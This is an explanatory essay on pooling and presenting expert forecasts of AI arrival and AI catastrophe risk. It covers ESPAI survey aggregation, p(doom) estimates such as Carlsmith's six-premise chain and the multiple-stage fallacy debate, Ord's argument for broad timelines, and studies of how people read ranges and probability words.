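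Another commenter simulated experts who all watch the same evidence accumulate but stop watching at different times. Those who watch longest know most and tend to give the most extreme probabilities. The geometric mean of odds did better because it gives extreme answers more influence. Commenters also reported that the geometric mean of odds and the median both beat the arithmetic mean on yes-or-no questions on Metaculus. That is real evidence, but forecasters on such questions can learn from their results whether their extreme answers are justified, and nobody has had that feedback on the arrival of AGI.

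The case for the median is that no single answer can move it far. In *Median Aggregation of Distribution Functions* (2013), Hora and colleagues showed that it is better calibrated than the mean when the experts are independent and individually well calibrated. It also usually gives the same curve in both directions, which was Adamczewski's reason for choosing it. With an odd number of rising curves, if the middle probability for 2050 is 40%, then half of the other forecasters have already reached 40% by 2050 and half have not, so 2050 is also the middle date for 40%. (With two forecasters the median is just the average, so the directions disagree again.)

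The drawback of the median is that it doesn't reflect how far away the other answers are. The median of the three AI forecasts is Cotra's curve, and it would still be Cotra's if Erdil's median were 4,000 years instead of 40.

### Answers of 0% and 100%

If one person says 0%, the geometric mean of odds gives a combined forecast of 0%, whatever the others say, because a probability of 0% means odds of zero and the method multiplies everyone's odds together. One answer of 100% makes the combined forecast 100%. If one person says 0% and another says 100%, the result is undefined.

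Such answers are common in ESPAI. The median answer for the chance of FAOL within 10 years was 0%, so at least half of the people asked gave that answer. Many of the fitted curves also come so close to 0% or 100% that software rounds them to exactly those values. Adamczewski points out that this rounding is asymmetric, because software can store a probability of 10⁻¹⁸ but rounds 1 − 10⁻¹⁸ to exactly 1. As a result, extreme confidence that AI will arrive overrides extreme confidence that it won't.

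An analyst could raise every answer below some floor to that floor, and cap very high answers similarly. The result then depends heavily on the floor. For two forecasts of 0% and 10%, a floor of 1% gives a pooled forecast of 3.2%, and a floor of 0.1% gives 1.0%. Adamczewski found that the geometric mean of odds roughly reproduced ESPAI's arithmetic mean if he raised everything below 10% to 10% and lowered everything above 90% to 90%. He considers that extreme, since the survey asked people for their 10% and 90% dates.

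### What pooling does to ESPAI's results

Grace and colleagues pooled the 2023 answers with the arithmetic mean of probabilities, separately for HLMI and FAOL. Adamczewski used the median and merged the two milestones, giving them equal weight.

| Pooled curve | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, arithmetic mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, arithmetic mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| HLMI and FAOL merged, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

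(The FAOL row is from Adamczewski's rerun. Grace and colleagues put the 50% date in 2116.)

The 26-year difference between the first and last rows, from 2047 to 2073, comes almost entirely from merging HLMI with the much later FAOL, not from the different pooling rule. When Adamczewski applied his method to each milestone separately, the 50% years stayed very close to the originals.

The pooling rule changes the width instead. If Adamczewski had merged the milestones but kept the arithmetic mean, the combined probability for any year would lie halfway between the two original curves. For 2047 it would be at least 30%, because HLMI is at 50% and FAOL passed 10% in 2037, whereas the median curve doesn't reach 20% until 2048. For 2110 it would be 65%, halfway between 80% and 50%, whereas the median curve reaches 80% by 2103. The median therefore makes both an early arrival and a very late one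 look less likely. Adamczewski also replaced the gamma curves, but that had very little effect.

He found the same pattern for every milestone he plotted. For the early years, most people give a low probability and a minority give a high one, which raises the mean above the median. For later years, most people are nearly certain the milestone will have arrived, and a doubtful minority lowers the mean below the median.

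For FAOL in 2080 and 2100, answers cluster near 0% and near 100%, so the median depends on which cluster is slightly larger. If 51 of 100 people say 99% and 49 say 1%, the median is 99%. If two people switch from 99% to 1%, the median falls to 1%, while the mean only moves from 51% to 49%. Neither number describes a typical respondent, but the mean stays near the middle when opinion is split. Adamczewski rates his confidence that the median is an improvement as "very low".

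### Why the mean date is useless

Averaging dates fails completely on ESPAI. These are the mean answers from people who were asked for years, whose median answers all lay between 5 and 100 years:

| Mean number of years until | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| 10% chance | 41 | 508,000 |
| 50% chance | 1,310 | 784,000 |
| 90% chance | 457,000 | 1.01 million |

Taken literally, the mean dates for FAOL imply that machines will take about half a million years to reach a 10% chance of being able to do every job. Because "never" counts as 100 million years, two such answers among roughly 390 people are enough to produce that figure.

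Removing the answers of "never" wouldn't solve the problem. A single one would have pushed the mean 50% date for HLMI above 100,000 years, so the mean of 1,310 must come from numerical answers, some of them very large. Dates can't be earlier than now but can be as late as anyone likes, so a few late answers dominate the mean. Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, shows with simulated data that averages of such heavy-tailed forecasts may never settle on a stable value, and that adding experts can make them worse. He advises collecting and pooling probability distributions instead of single estimates.

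### What "experts believe"

Newspapers and policy papers often report a pooled curve as "experts believe there is a 50% chance by 2047", which suggests a shared opinion. But in ESPAI, about one respondent in seven put the chance of HLMI within 40 years at 10% or less, and about one in seven put it at 95% or more. Researchers may not realise how divided they are. When Grace and colleagues asked how much respondents disagreed with the typical AI researcher about the timing of HLMI, 44% answered "not much" and only 10% "a lot".

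"The median expert thinks" is more accurate but still imprecise, because the expert with the median answer for 2048 may not have the median answer for 2103, and ESPAI asked nobody about either year. Adamczewski admits that his own suggested summary is imprecise in this way. For readers who want something very short, he suggests saying that experts think full automation is most likely to become feasible between 2048 and 2103. That is better than a single year, but it omits that 40% of the pooled probability lies outside those dates.

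A related mistake is to read a share of people as a pooled probability. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports a survey in which half of the respondents expected HLMI by 2030 and 90% expected it by 2040. This doesn't mean that the group gave HLMI a 90% chance by 2040. All three forecasters in Habryka's dialogue "expected" AI to be able to replace remote workers within 40 years, in the sense that their medians were no later than that, but their average probability was 80% with the curves assumed above. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* avoids this ambiguity by stating that its aggregate is the median of each forecaster's median, though that aggregate still doesn't show how uncertain the forecasters were.

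Whoever publishes a pooled curve should name the pooling rule and the number of people, and give at least two points on the curve, each with the range covering the middle half of individual probabilities. For the merged ESPAI forecast, one such point is the 20% chance by 2048, with a middle half running from 1% to 60%. Showing the result under a second rule also helps, because there is no way to tell from the data which rule is right. A small panel can publish everyone's answer, for example "the three forecasters gave 60%, 13% and 1% for arrival within 5 years, which averages 25%".

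## Stating the probability of a catastrophe

A forecast that an AI capability will arrive in "between 2 and 18 years" gives a range of possible outcomes, such as arrival in year 3 or year 15. A catastrophe either happens by its deadline or doesn't, so a forecaster who gives its probability as "between 5% and 50%" is expressing doubt about the estimate itself. With more evidence, the forecaster might settle on 5%, 50% or something in between.

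Shane Legg gave a range when Alexander Kruel asked him in a 2011 interview how likely badly made AI was to cause human extinction. For extinction within about a year of human-level AI, Legg answered "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and added that he didn't think anybody had a good estimate.

### Why the mean is the number to act on

Suppose Legg thought the two figures equally likely to be right. The chance of extinction is then

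0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 50% = 27.5%.

If 200 situations like this one were split evenly between a 5% risk and a 50% risk, about 5 of the first hundred and 50 of the second would end in catastrophe, for a total of 55 out of 200, or 27.5%. The geometric mean of the odds, one of the rules for pooling several people's forecasts, gives about 19%. Someone who used that figure would expect only 37 catastrophes and would spend too little on preventing them.

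Legg gave no weights, so 27.5% isn't his forecast. If he had thought 5% four times as likely to be right as 50%, the mean would be 14%. A range for a single yes-or-no event is therefore incomplete without weights or a mean. His answer also assumed that the AI was "badly made", as Kruel's question specified, so the overall risk would be his answer multiplied by the chance that people do make the AI badly.

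### A typical value of 1.6%

Bates, a health economist, argued in *'Dissolving' AI Risk* (first posted in 2022 under the name Froolow) that most people overestimate the risk of an AI catastrophe because they ignore how uncertain their estimates are. He entered the essay in a contest about the chance of a catastrophe from out-of-control AGI, assuming that someone builds AGI. He divided the path to catastrophe into steps and asked readers of three online communities for the probability of each. Of the 42 people who answered, 14 considered themselves at least marginally expert.

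A computer then picked one respondent's answer at random for each step, so the answers could come from different people, and multiplied the answers together. It did this 5,000 times. About half of the results were below 3%, and about one in 20 was 50% or higher. The arithmetic mean was about 9.6%, but Bates used the geometric mean of the odds, 1.6%, as his headline figure. He concluded that we probably live in a world where the risk is under 3%.

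The typical result is so low because multiplying by one low answer makes the whole product small, and high answers can't offset it. Four steps at 60% give 13%. A fifth step at 10% reduces this to 1.3%, and a sixth step can't raise it, even at 100%.

Bates is right about this, but the chance of a catastrophe is the mean. If 5% of the results are 50% or higher, they add at least 2.5 percentage points to the overall probability, which is more than 1.6%. Several commenters on the essay made this objection, and it is decisive if the simulated results describe the worlds we might be in. On Bates's numbers, someone deciding how much to spend on prevention should use 9.6%.

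Bates had borrowed his method from a 2018 paper on why we see no aliens, and the difference between the two problems helps explain the mistake. Suppose a coin toss decided whether the universe would contain 10 billion alien civilisations or none. The mean number of civilisations would be 5 billion, which is misleading because nobody should be surprised to see none. The mean is not misleading for the probability that any exist, which is 50%, the mean of 100% and 0%. Bates replied to his critics that he had only a weak preference for the geometric mean and cared mostly about showing the whole distribution.

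### What the spread is good for

Showing the distribution helps people decide whether to look for more evidence. Suppose a disaster would cost $100 billion, and a government can pay $20 billion for a safeguard that rules it out. With a risk of 27.5%, the expected loss is $27.5 billion, so the safeguard is worth buying. Suppose also that the risk is equally likely to be 5% or 50%, and a study could reveal which. If it is 5%, the government should skip the safeguard and accept an expected loss of $5 billion. If it is 50%, the government should still buy the safeguard. The study lowers the average cost from $20 billion to $12.5 billion, so it is worth up to $7.5 billion. The study would be worth nothing to someone certain that the risk was 27.5%.

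Bates's practical advice doesn't depend on the 1.6% figure. He wanted funders to spend more on finding out whether the risk is high or low, and thought the most informative question was whether people could contain an AI that was trying to take power.

The spread is only useful if the forecaster explains what it depends on. One commenter pointed out that the same 10% risk can come from an even chance that the risk is 1% or 19%, or from a 10% chance that it is 99.1% and a 90% chance that it is 0.1%. Research helps only if it can show which figure applies. The difference might also depend on something people can change, such as whether only well-funded companies with safety teams are able to build AGI. A government may then do better to act than to commission research. "5% if companies can reliably detect deception by their AI systems, 50% if they can't, and I think each is equally likely"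 is much more useful to readers than "5% to 50%".

### Multiplying the steps

Bates adapted his steps from Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), a report for the funder Open Philanthropy that first appeared in April 2021. It concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as hacking or military strategy, and that make plans with an understanding of what power would let them do. Carlsmith estimated the chance that each of six premises would hold by 2070, assuming that the ones before it did:

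| Premise | Probability, given the earlier ones | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Such systems become possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than dangerous ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems seek power in unintended ways and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
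| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded this to 5% and said he would add a percentage point or two for scenarios that don't fit all the premises. In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10%. The note announcing the change gives no new figures for the premises, so readers can't tell which of them he had changed his mind about. He acknowledged how unstable the original estimate was. Low and high values for the premises gave totals from about 1% to about 40%, and his own best guess moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about.

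Multiplying is correct even when the events depend on each other, as long as each probability takes the earlier events into account. The difficulty comes from doubt about the probabilities. Suppose there are two steps, and the forecaster thinks each is equally likely to have a 10% or a 90% chance. The mean for each step is 50%. If the two doubts are independent, the chance that both steps happen is 50% × 50% = 25%. But if both chances are high or both are low, because they depend on the same unknown fact, it is

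0.5 × (10% × 10%) + 0.5 × (90% × 90%) = 41%.

The mean of the product of two quantities is the product of their means plus their covariance, which measures how far they move together. Here the covariance is 0.16, which accounts for the difference between 25% and 41%. This dependence matters much more in a long chain. With six such steps, the answer is 1.6% if the doubts are independent and 27% if they move together.

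The forecaster in this example can get the right answer by properly updating the chance of each step on the steps before it. If the first step happens, this is probably one of the 90% cases, so the second step has an 82% chance instead of 50%. The chance of both steps is then 50% × 82% = 41%. If the first three steps happen, the fourth should have a chance of about 90%. Few people would raise their later answers that much by intuition.

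Careless companies and weak governments could be common causes of this sort for AI, since they would make several of Carlsmith's later premises more likely at once. He notes that a simulation that draws each premise's probability from its own range misses some of these correlations.

The effect was large in Bates's data too. When he multiplied each respondent's own answers instead of mixing answers from different people, the arithmetic mean rose from 9.6% to about 17%. People who were pessimistic about one step tended to be pessimistic about others, and random mixing removed that pattern. The pattern may not all belong in the estimate, since some people may simply give high numbers to everything. But because mixing nearly halves the estimated risk, analysts who use it should at least report both results.

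### Do long chains push the answer down?

In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argues that Carlsmith's 5% estimate is far too low, partly because it multiplies the probabilities of a chain of steps. People who want to seem reasonably uncertain tend to give each step a probability near 50%, which pushes the answer for *n* steps towards 1 in 2ⁿ, or 12.5% for three steps and 1.6% for six.

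Eliezer Yudkowsky, also of MIRI, calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. His colleague Harms lists the three errors Yudkowsky says it consists of: people don't update enough on the earlier steps, overlook other routes to the same outcome, and avoid probabilities close to 0% or 100%. Carlsmith accepts the second point, so he describes his product as a lower bound.

Soares couldn't entirely avoid the effect. He gave 85%, 95% and 95% for a three-step version of the argument, which multiply to 77%. His quick estimates for the six-step version multiplied to 69%, although he was watching for this bias. Carlsmith's own three-step version (65%, 35% and 20%) gave about 5%, the same as his original. This is weak evidence that the number of steps didn't matter, because he was already used to thinking in terms of the six premises and had tried to keep his answers consistent.

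Carlsmith replied that some outcomes do require many things to happen. A forecast that someone will win the lottery and soon afterwards be struck by lightning while being eaten by a shark should get a tiny probability, and merging the steps would hide how much the forecast assumes. He also doubted that routes outside his premises made up more than half of the risk. But he conceded that the step from a trillion dollars of damage to the loss of all human power might deserve a higher probability, because the two are closely linked.

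A recent estimate led to the same dispute. The philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog, reviewing Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, multiplied five steps to get a 2.6% chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI:

90% × 30% × 30% × 40% × 80% = 2.6%.

He knew about the fallacy and argued that he had avoided it by making each step conditional on the earlier ones. He added that people also make the opposite mistake, accepting a story with many uncertain steps without multiplying their probabilities. Harms replied that intending to condition on earlier steps doesn't guarantee doing it well enough.

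Breaking an outcome into a chain of steps lowers the probability a forecaster gives it, whether the outcome is catastrophe or survival. Harms imagines someone who splits survival over the next century into a hundred years and gives each year a modest-sounding 99%, which results in a 63% chance of extinction. Soares gives a shorter example in which humanity needs enough time (50%), an easy technical problem (75%) and a competent research culture (60%), so its chance of survival is only 22.5%. Carlsmith objects that humanity might survive without meeting all three conditions.

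A forecaster can check one kind of chain against the other. If one gives 5% for catastrophe and the other gives 22.5% for survival, 72.5% is unexplained, and the forecaster should distrust both numbers until they add up to 100%. Asking for the overall probability directly also helps. In Bates's survey, the direct answers roughly matched the products of the step probabilities. This is mild evidence that the chain hadn't distorted the estimates, although people answering both on the same form may have adjusted one to fit the other.

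### Extinction in the ESPAI survey

Most of the researchers in the 2023 ESPAI survey who gave a probability of extinction had no chain of steps to fill in. They typed one number in reply to one question, and the wording still made a difference. Grace and colleagues report these answers:

| Event | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% | 16.2% |
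| The same, within the next 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
| The same outcome, caused by human inability to control advanced AI | 10% | 19.4% |

Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause extinction, so extinction from loss of control can't be more likely than extinction from AI advances overall. Yet the median and mean estimates for loss of control are higher. Naming a cause may make the outcome easier to imagine. Different people may also have answered each question, as with HLMI and FAOL.

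The medians make the answers to the questions look further apart than they are. The share of respondents who put the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction at 10% or more ranged from 37.8% to 51.4%, depending on the question. The 51.4% must belong to the question about control, since a median of 5% means that fewer than half gave 10% or more. If another 1.5% of that group had answered 5% instead of 10% or more, the median would have dropped below 10%. People mostly answer such questions in round numbers, so a small change in opinion can double or halve the median.

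A common summary of these results is that half of AI researchers expect a 10% risk of human extinction. This uses the highest of the published shares and omits the words "at least", although some of those respondents said 50% or 90%. It also omits disempowerment, which humanity could survive. The word "expect" makes the summary easy to shorten to "half of AI researchers expect human extinction", but someone who gives extinction a 10% chance thinks it probably won't happen. 68.3% of respondents thought that good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, and 48% of them still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome.

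Writers also make the opposite error and report a probability as a share of people. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that when ESPAI asked in what year AI would exceed human performance, the median expert answered 2061 and "10% answered 2026". But 2026 is probably the year by which the survey's combined forecast reached a 10% chance, which could be the case even if no expert had named that year.

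An accurate summary of the extinction results is only slightly longer than the common one: "The median researcher gave a 5% or 10% chance, depending on how the question was worded, that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power."

### Missing deadlines and conditions

Only one of the three ESPAI questions has a deadline, and most publicly stated estimates of "p(doom)", slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe, have none. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates from eleven well-known people, ranging from less than 0.01% for the AI researcher Yann LeCun to 99.9% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. It notes that "doom" can mean extinction, permanent disempowerment or any existential catastrophe. But it gives no dates for the estimates, and it lists them directly after ESPAI's mean of 14.4%, which covers only the next 100 years.

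The deadline can change the stated probability more than a real disagreement would. Someone who thinks there is a constant 0.5% chance of catastrophe each year should say 5% for the next 10 years, 22% for the next 50 and 39% for the next 100. Three people with this view could appear in a list with very different figures if each used a different deadline. Legg raised this problem with Kruel in 2011, saying that humans would probably go extinct eventually, and that extinction within a year of human-level AI was very different from extinction within a million years.

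Researchers still use the undated question. In November 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) put it to 241 language models from 33 developers. The median answer was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of answers ran from 3.5% to 15.8%, a much narrower range than among human experts. The models may agree because they learned from much the same text, so the narrow range is weak evidence of their accuracy. Because the question has no deadline, nobody can compare the 10% with a forecast for 2050, or tell whether an answer of 15% reflects a higher estimate of the risk or a longer period.

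Bentham's Bulldog didn't state a deadline for his 2.6% either. When Harms asked, he said he had meant any time until the very distant future. His first step, a 10% chance that nobody ever builds superintelligence, included the possibility of a worldwide ban. The figure therefore partly reflects the chance that people will act on the danger, which makes it a poor guide to how dangerous it would be to carry on without a ban. It also leaves out deliberate misuse of AI, to which he gave a further 8%, so it is less than half of the total risk he sees from AI.

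Adding a condition can make a figure equally hard to compare. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of the audience at a Harvard event. The organisers adapted ESPAI's undated question and added a remark in brackets about AI advancing "unimpeded". The mean answer before the event was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% in ESPAI. The paper lists the added condition as one possible reason for the gap, along with the self-selected audience, the use of ranges instead of free answers, and two years of AI progress. Nobody can tell how much of the gap each explains. The organisers could have measured the effect of the condition by giving half of the audience the original wording.

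Carlsmith's estimate shows that the missing information can be stated briefly. He gave a 5% chance that AI systems seeking power against their makers' intentions would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He gave a 65% chance to his first premise, that such systems would become feasible by then. Dividing 5% by 65% gives a chance of catastrophe of about 8% if they do.

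## Presenting the forecast to policymakers

Policymakers usually need to know how likely an AI capability is to arrive before a date already in their calendar, such as the end of a budget period or the next election. The median in the running example, 6 years, doesn't give this probability. With a lognormal curve, the same forecast gives a 10% chance that the capability arrives within a two-year budget, a 32% chance that it arrives within a four-year term of office, and an 8% chance that it takes more than 20 years.

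A government can use the chance that the capability is still absent after 20 years to judge how likely today's preparations are to go unused for decades. This figure depends heavily on the chance that the capability never arrives. If the forecaster puts that chance at 20%, the 20-year figure rises from 8% to 26%, while the two-year figure hardly changes.

A briefing also needs to state the forecast's conditions, especially whether it assumes that governments do nothing to slow AI, and what would change the estimate. In August 2026, Kokotajlo gave a Superhuman AI Researcher a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Less than three months later, Lifland and colleagues, including Kokotajlo, all thought it likely to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. The largest reason was METR's estimate of how fast Anthropic was progressing. An official briefed in August could have prepared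 for the change if the forecast had named that measurement and the level that would bring the date forward.

### Ord's case for broad timelines

In an essay on broad timelines for Forethought, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that nearly everyone should spread their probability over a wide range of dates. Well-informed people disagree by decades, and they draw on evidence from different fields that no one person can fully judge. Anyone with a narrow range must think it very unlikely that those who disagree see things more clearly, but in a dispute between equals, the other side should see more clearly about half the time. Many of the experts have broad distributions themselves, including those known for predicting an early arrival.

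The essay converts Kokotajlo's early 2026 distribution into American presidential terms. The first column of figures below comes from the essay, and the other two follow from it.

| Presidential term | Chance of arrival in the term | Chance of arrival by its end | Chance in the term if AI has not arrived before it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current, to January 2029 | 28% | 28% | 28% |
| Next, to January 2033 | 35% | 63% | 49% |
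| The one after, to January 2037 | 13% | 76% | 35% |
| All later terms | 24% | – | – |

The last column is for the officials who will be in office at the time. On this forecast, an administration that takes over in January 2029 before the AI has arrived should treat the AI's arrival during its term as an even bet. Today's administration would be wrong to leave the matter to its successor because of the 35%, since its own 28% is not much lower.

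The conversion is also flawed because Kokotajlo's distribution is for TED-AI, a level of capability, while Ord describes the 28% as the chance of "transformative AI", which he defines by its effects on the world. Those effects could come before or after the capability. The figures also went out of date quickly. By November, Lifland and colleagues put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at 35–65%, assuming no deliberate slowdown.

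Ord warns policymakers against picking whichever date in a wide range suits them. He compares this to a mayor who hears that the nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't, because the experts also consider no eruption credible. He also warns against waiting for the uncertainty to shrink, which he thinks is unlikely to happen until it is too late for anything but blunt, hurried measures. The METR estimate suggests that forecasters can learn a good deal before then, but even a large update came only a year or so before the predicted event, which is too late to start a five-year programme.

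### Giving early dates more weight

Ord recommends that governments hedge against an early arrival, because that is when they would be least prepared. He is less sure that people who already work on AI risk should shift further toward early dates, since many of them may be betting on those dates rather than hedging. Founding a research field or training a generation of specialists takes years to produce results, but the results can be enormous. He gives an arrival within five years about a 1 in 5 chance, so a five-year project keeps about 80% of the value it would have with no deadline. In the running example, the chance of arrival within five years is 42%, so the project would keep 58%.

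One reader of the essay replied that most people should still concentrate on early dates. The reader argued that policies are easier to design for a world that resembles today's, and that there is more to gain by preparing for an early arrival because it is more dangerous. The reader also thought that work aimed at early dates usually remains useful if AI comes late, while work aimed at late dates helps less if AI comes early. They gave full automation of AI research a 50% chance within five years, so the disagreement with Ord was partly about the probabilities.

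The rest of the argument is about what to do with a given probability. Suppose that a government in the running example can afford one of two programmes. An emergency plan would prevent $20 billion of harm if the capability arrives within 2 years, and nothing otherwise. A retraining scheme would prevent $1.5 billion of harm if it arrives later. The expected benefits are

10% × $20 billion = $2 billion

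90% × $1.5 billion = $1.35 billion.

The emergency plan is the better choice even though the early arrival it prepares for probably won't happen. Early arrival accounts for about 60% of the total expected benefit (2 out of 3.35). That 60% is a decision weight, meaning a probability multiplied by what is at stake.

Suppose the forecast gives a 10% chance of arrival within 2 years, but an adviser reports the decision weight instead and tells the minister that the chance is 60%. The minister's economists will then multiply by the stakes, as they should with any probability, although the weight already includes them. They will conclude that the emergency plan is worth 20 times as much as the retraining scheme instead of 1.5 times. Other departments will use the same figure for decisions with different stakes, such as whether to build a power station that takes ten years. And if forecasters regularly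 announce 60% for events that happen one time in ten, people will stop listening to them. An adviser who thinks that early arrival deserves more attention should report the 10% and explain how much harm is at stake.

### Whether a range costs trust

Advisers sometimes leave out the uncertainty because they fear it will make them look incompetent. van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, tested this fear in four experiments with 4,249 people. In the first, 1,122 people read a short text that gave the number of unemployed people in Britain, the number of tigers in India or the rise in global temperature. Some saw only the figure, some also saw a range, such as "minimum 1,413,000 to maximum 1,555,000", and some also read that there was some uncertainty and the figure could be somewhat higher or lower.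 Everyone then rated how much they trusted the number and the people who had produced it.

The table gives the combined results of the four experiments, measured in standard deviations and compared with people who saw the figure alone.

| Effect on | Adding a range | Adding a statement that the figure is uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| How uncertain the number seemed | +0.43 | +0.88 |
| Trust in the number | −0.15 | −0.55 |
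| Trust in the source | −0.03 | −0.21 |

Readers noticed the range and trusted the number slightly less, which is reasonable, but they trusted its source about as much as before. The vague statement had a worse effect on every measure. In another experiment, on the live BBC News website, 1,531 readers saw one of three versions of an article on unemployment. Adding "between 3.7% and 4.1%" to the headline rate of 3.9% made the figure seem a little less certain but had no measurable effect on trust.

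In the third experiment, about a fall in unemployment of 116,000, the wording affected readers' trust. A range of 17,000 to 215,000 reduced trust when given without the central figure, but not measurably when given with it. The upper end of that range is nearly 13 times the lower end, so it is proportionally wider than the 2 to 18 years of the running example. Adding only the word "estimated" had no effect on trust because readers didn't notice any uncertainty.

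All these figures described the present or recent past, which people could in principle measure better, but an AI forecast is about the future. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, compared present and future figures in May 2020 with 2,309 people in Britain. Half read about the current number of daily deaths from COVID-19 (555, with a range of 439 to 698), and half read about the number expected for the coming week (591, with a range of 371 to 1,081). As before, some people saw no range and some saw a vague statement instead. On a seven-point scale, trust in the number averaged 4.12 with no stated uncertainty, 4.23 with a range and 3.76 with the vague statement, and the pattern was much the same for both kinds of figure. Trust in the source did not measurably change.

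A projection for next week is very different from a forecast of AI that may be decades away, and the participants were members of the public, not officials. Earlier results were also more mixed. The review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes research on environmental risks in which ranges suggested honesty and competence to 25–49% of participants, and dishonesty and incompetence to 8–20%. So an adviser who gives a range may lose the trust of a few listeners, but there is little evidence that listeners in general become less trusting.

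There is good reason to avoid vague admissions of ignorance. Ord imagines a clever policymaker summing up Kokotajlo's distribution as "you have no idea when it will happen", followed by the range, from next year to six presidential terms away, and a 1 in 5 chance that even this range is wrong. He thinks this is a pretty good summary, though he admits that "no idea" undersells the information. The experiments suggest dropping "you have no idea when it will happen", since the range and the 1 in 5 chance already convey the uncertainty.

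### Probability words

Many official reports use words such as "likely" instead of numbers. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) defines each of these words and prints the definitions in its reports. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, asked 223 volunteers to read 13 sentences based on the panel's 2007 report and estimate the probability its authors intended. Some saw only the words, some could also check the IPCC's definitions at any time, and the rest saw a numerical range beside the word in every sentence.

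| Phrase | Official meaning | Median reading without numbers in the sentence | Median reading with a range beside the word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Above 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | Above 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | Below 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | Below 10% | 33% | 17% |

Without numbers, the typical reader made no distinction between "unlikely" and "very unlikely". A quarter of people took "very likely" to mean less than 70%. Being able to look up the official list helped only slightly. With the range in the sentence, the share of estimates that fell outside the official meaning dropped from 53% to 41%, which is an improvement but still leaves many people giving an answer that contradicts the numbers in front of them. (One of the three "very unlikely" sentences contained a double negative, which may have confused some readers.)

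The problem extends beyond Illinois, where the volunteers lived. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) summarises a later survey with almost 11,000 responses in 17 languages. In every sample, people read the phrases as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, and adding numbers beside the words brought their readings closer to the official meanings. According to Fordham University, where Budescu works, the numbers doubled the rate of correct readings for the most extreme phrases. The European Food Safety Authority has adapted the IPCC scale for its own use, and its *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* notes that researchers agree in criticising the use of such words without numbers.

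In AI forecasts, the errors matter most for small probabilities of very bad outcomes. An expert who puts the risk of a catastrophe at 5% might tell a parliamentary committee that it is "very unlikely". If the committee's members read the phrase as the volunteers did, the typical member would take the risk to be about one in three. The expert could add the number in two words, as in "very unlikely, about 5%". The November forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher will "likely" arrive in 2027 has the same problem. Under the IPCC's definition, "likely" would mean a probability above 66%, but readers can't tell from the word alone whether the forecasters meant 55% or 85%.

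Budescu and colleagues add that a precise probability is of little use if the event is vague. They recommend defining the event as precisely as possible and giving a range as narrow as the evidence allows, instead of the same wide range every time. People in their experiment who saw narrower ranges took the phrases to be more precise. For "very likely", the average spread of their readings was 11 percentage points, compared with 23 among people who saw the full official ranges.

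### The Bank of England's fan charts

For years the Bank of England published its inflation and growth forecasts as fan charts, in which shaded bands spread out from a central line to show the range of likely outcomes. The central line was the mode, which can mislead readers when the risks are lopsided, just as naming the most likely year for AI can. Suppose the distribution for inflation consists of two halves of bell curves joined at the mode, with the upper half twice as wide as the lower. Two-thirds of the probability then lies above the line, so a reader who takes the line as the middle of the forecast will expect too little inflation.

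Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US Federal Reserve, reviewed the Bank's methods in *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England* (2024). MNI's *Bernanke review tells BOE to shift to scenario analysis* reports that he concluded the fan charts had "weak conceptual foundations", received little attention from the public and "should be eliminated". He wanted the Bank to put less emphasis on its central forecast and regularly publish alternative scenarios. The Bank accepted all twelve of his recommendations.

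Bernanke's verdict doesn't mean that the probabilities were bad, because an audience may remember nothing from an accurate chart. In *Forecasting Macroeconomic Risks in the UK* (Aikman, Bidder and colleagues, 2025), economists from the Bank and several universities compared the old charts with what happened and found that those for inflation were relatively well calibrated and those for growth less so.

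The Bank has since tried several combinations of forecasts and scenarios. In April 2026 it replaced its single forecast with three scenarios because the war in Iran had made the outlook so uncertain (Reuters, 2026). Taylor (2026) later argued in *Central reservations*, a speech on the Bank's methods, that the central forecast would remain central to the rate-setting committee's work. By November the Bank had returned to a central projection, which its *Monetary Policy Report* (Bank of England, 2026) calls a reasonable baseline, and set two scenarios beside it.

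Policymakers can plan for a scenario more easily than for a shaded band on a chart, because a scenario has a cause they can follow, such as a long rise in energy prices. But without a probability, they can't tell how much weight to give it. In the mildest of the April scenarios, inflation peaked at a little over 3.5% at the end of 2026. The November projection showed it rising to around 5% by the middle of 2027. A company that had planned for the mild scenario needed to know whether its probability was one in two or one in ten.

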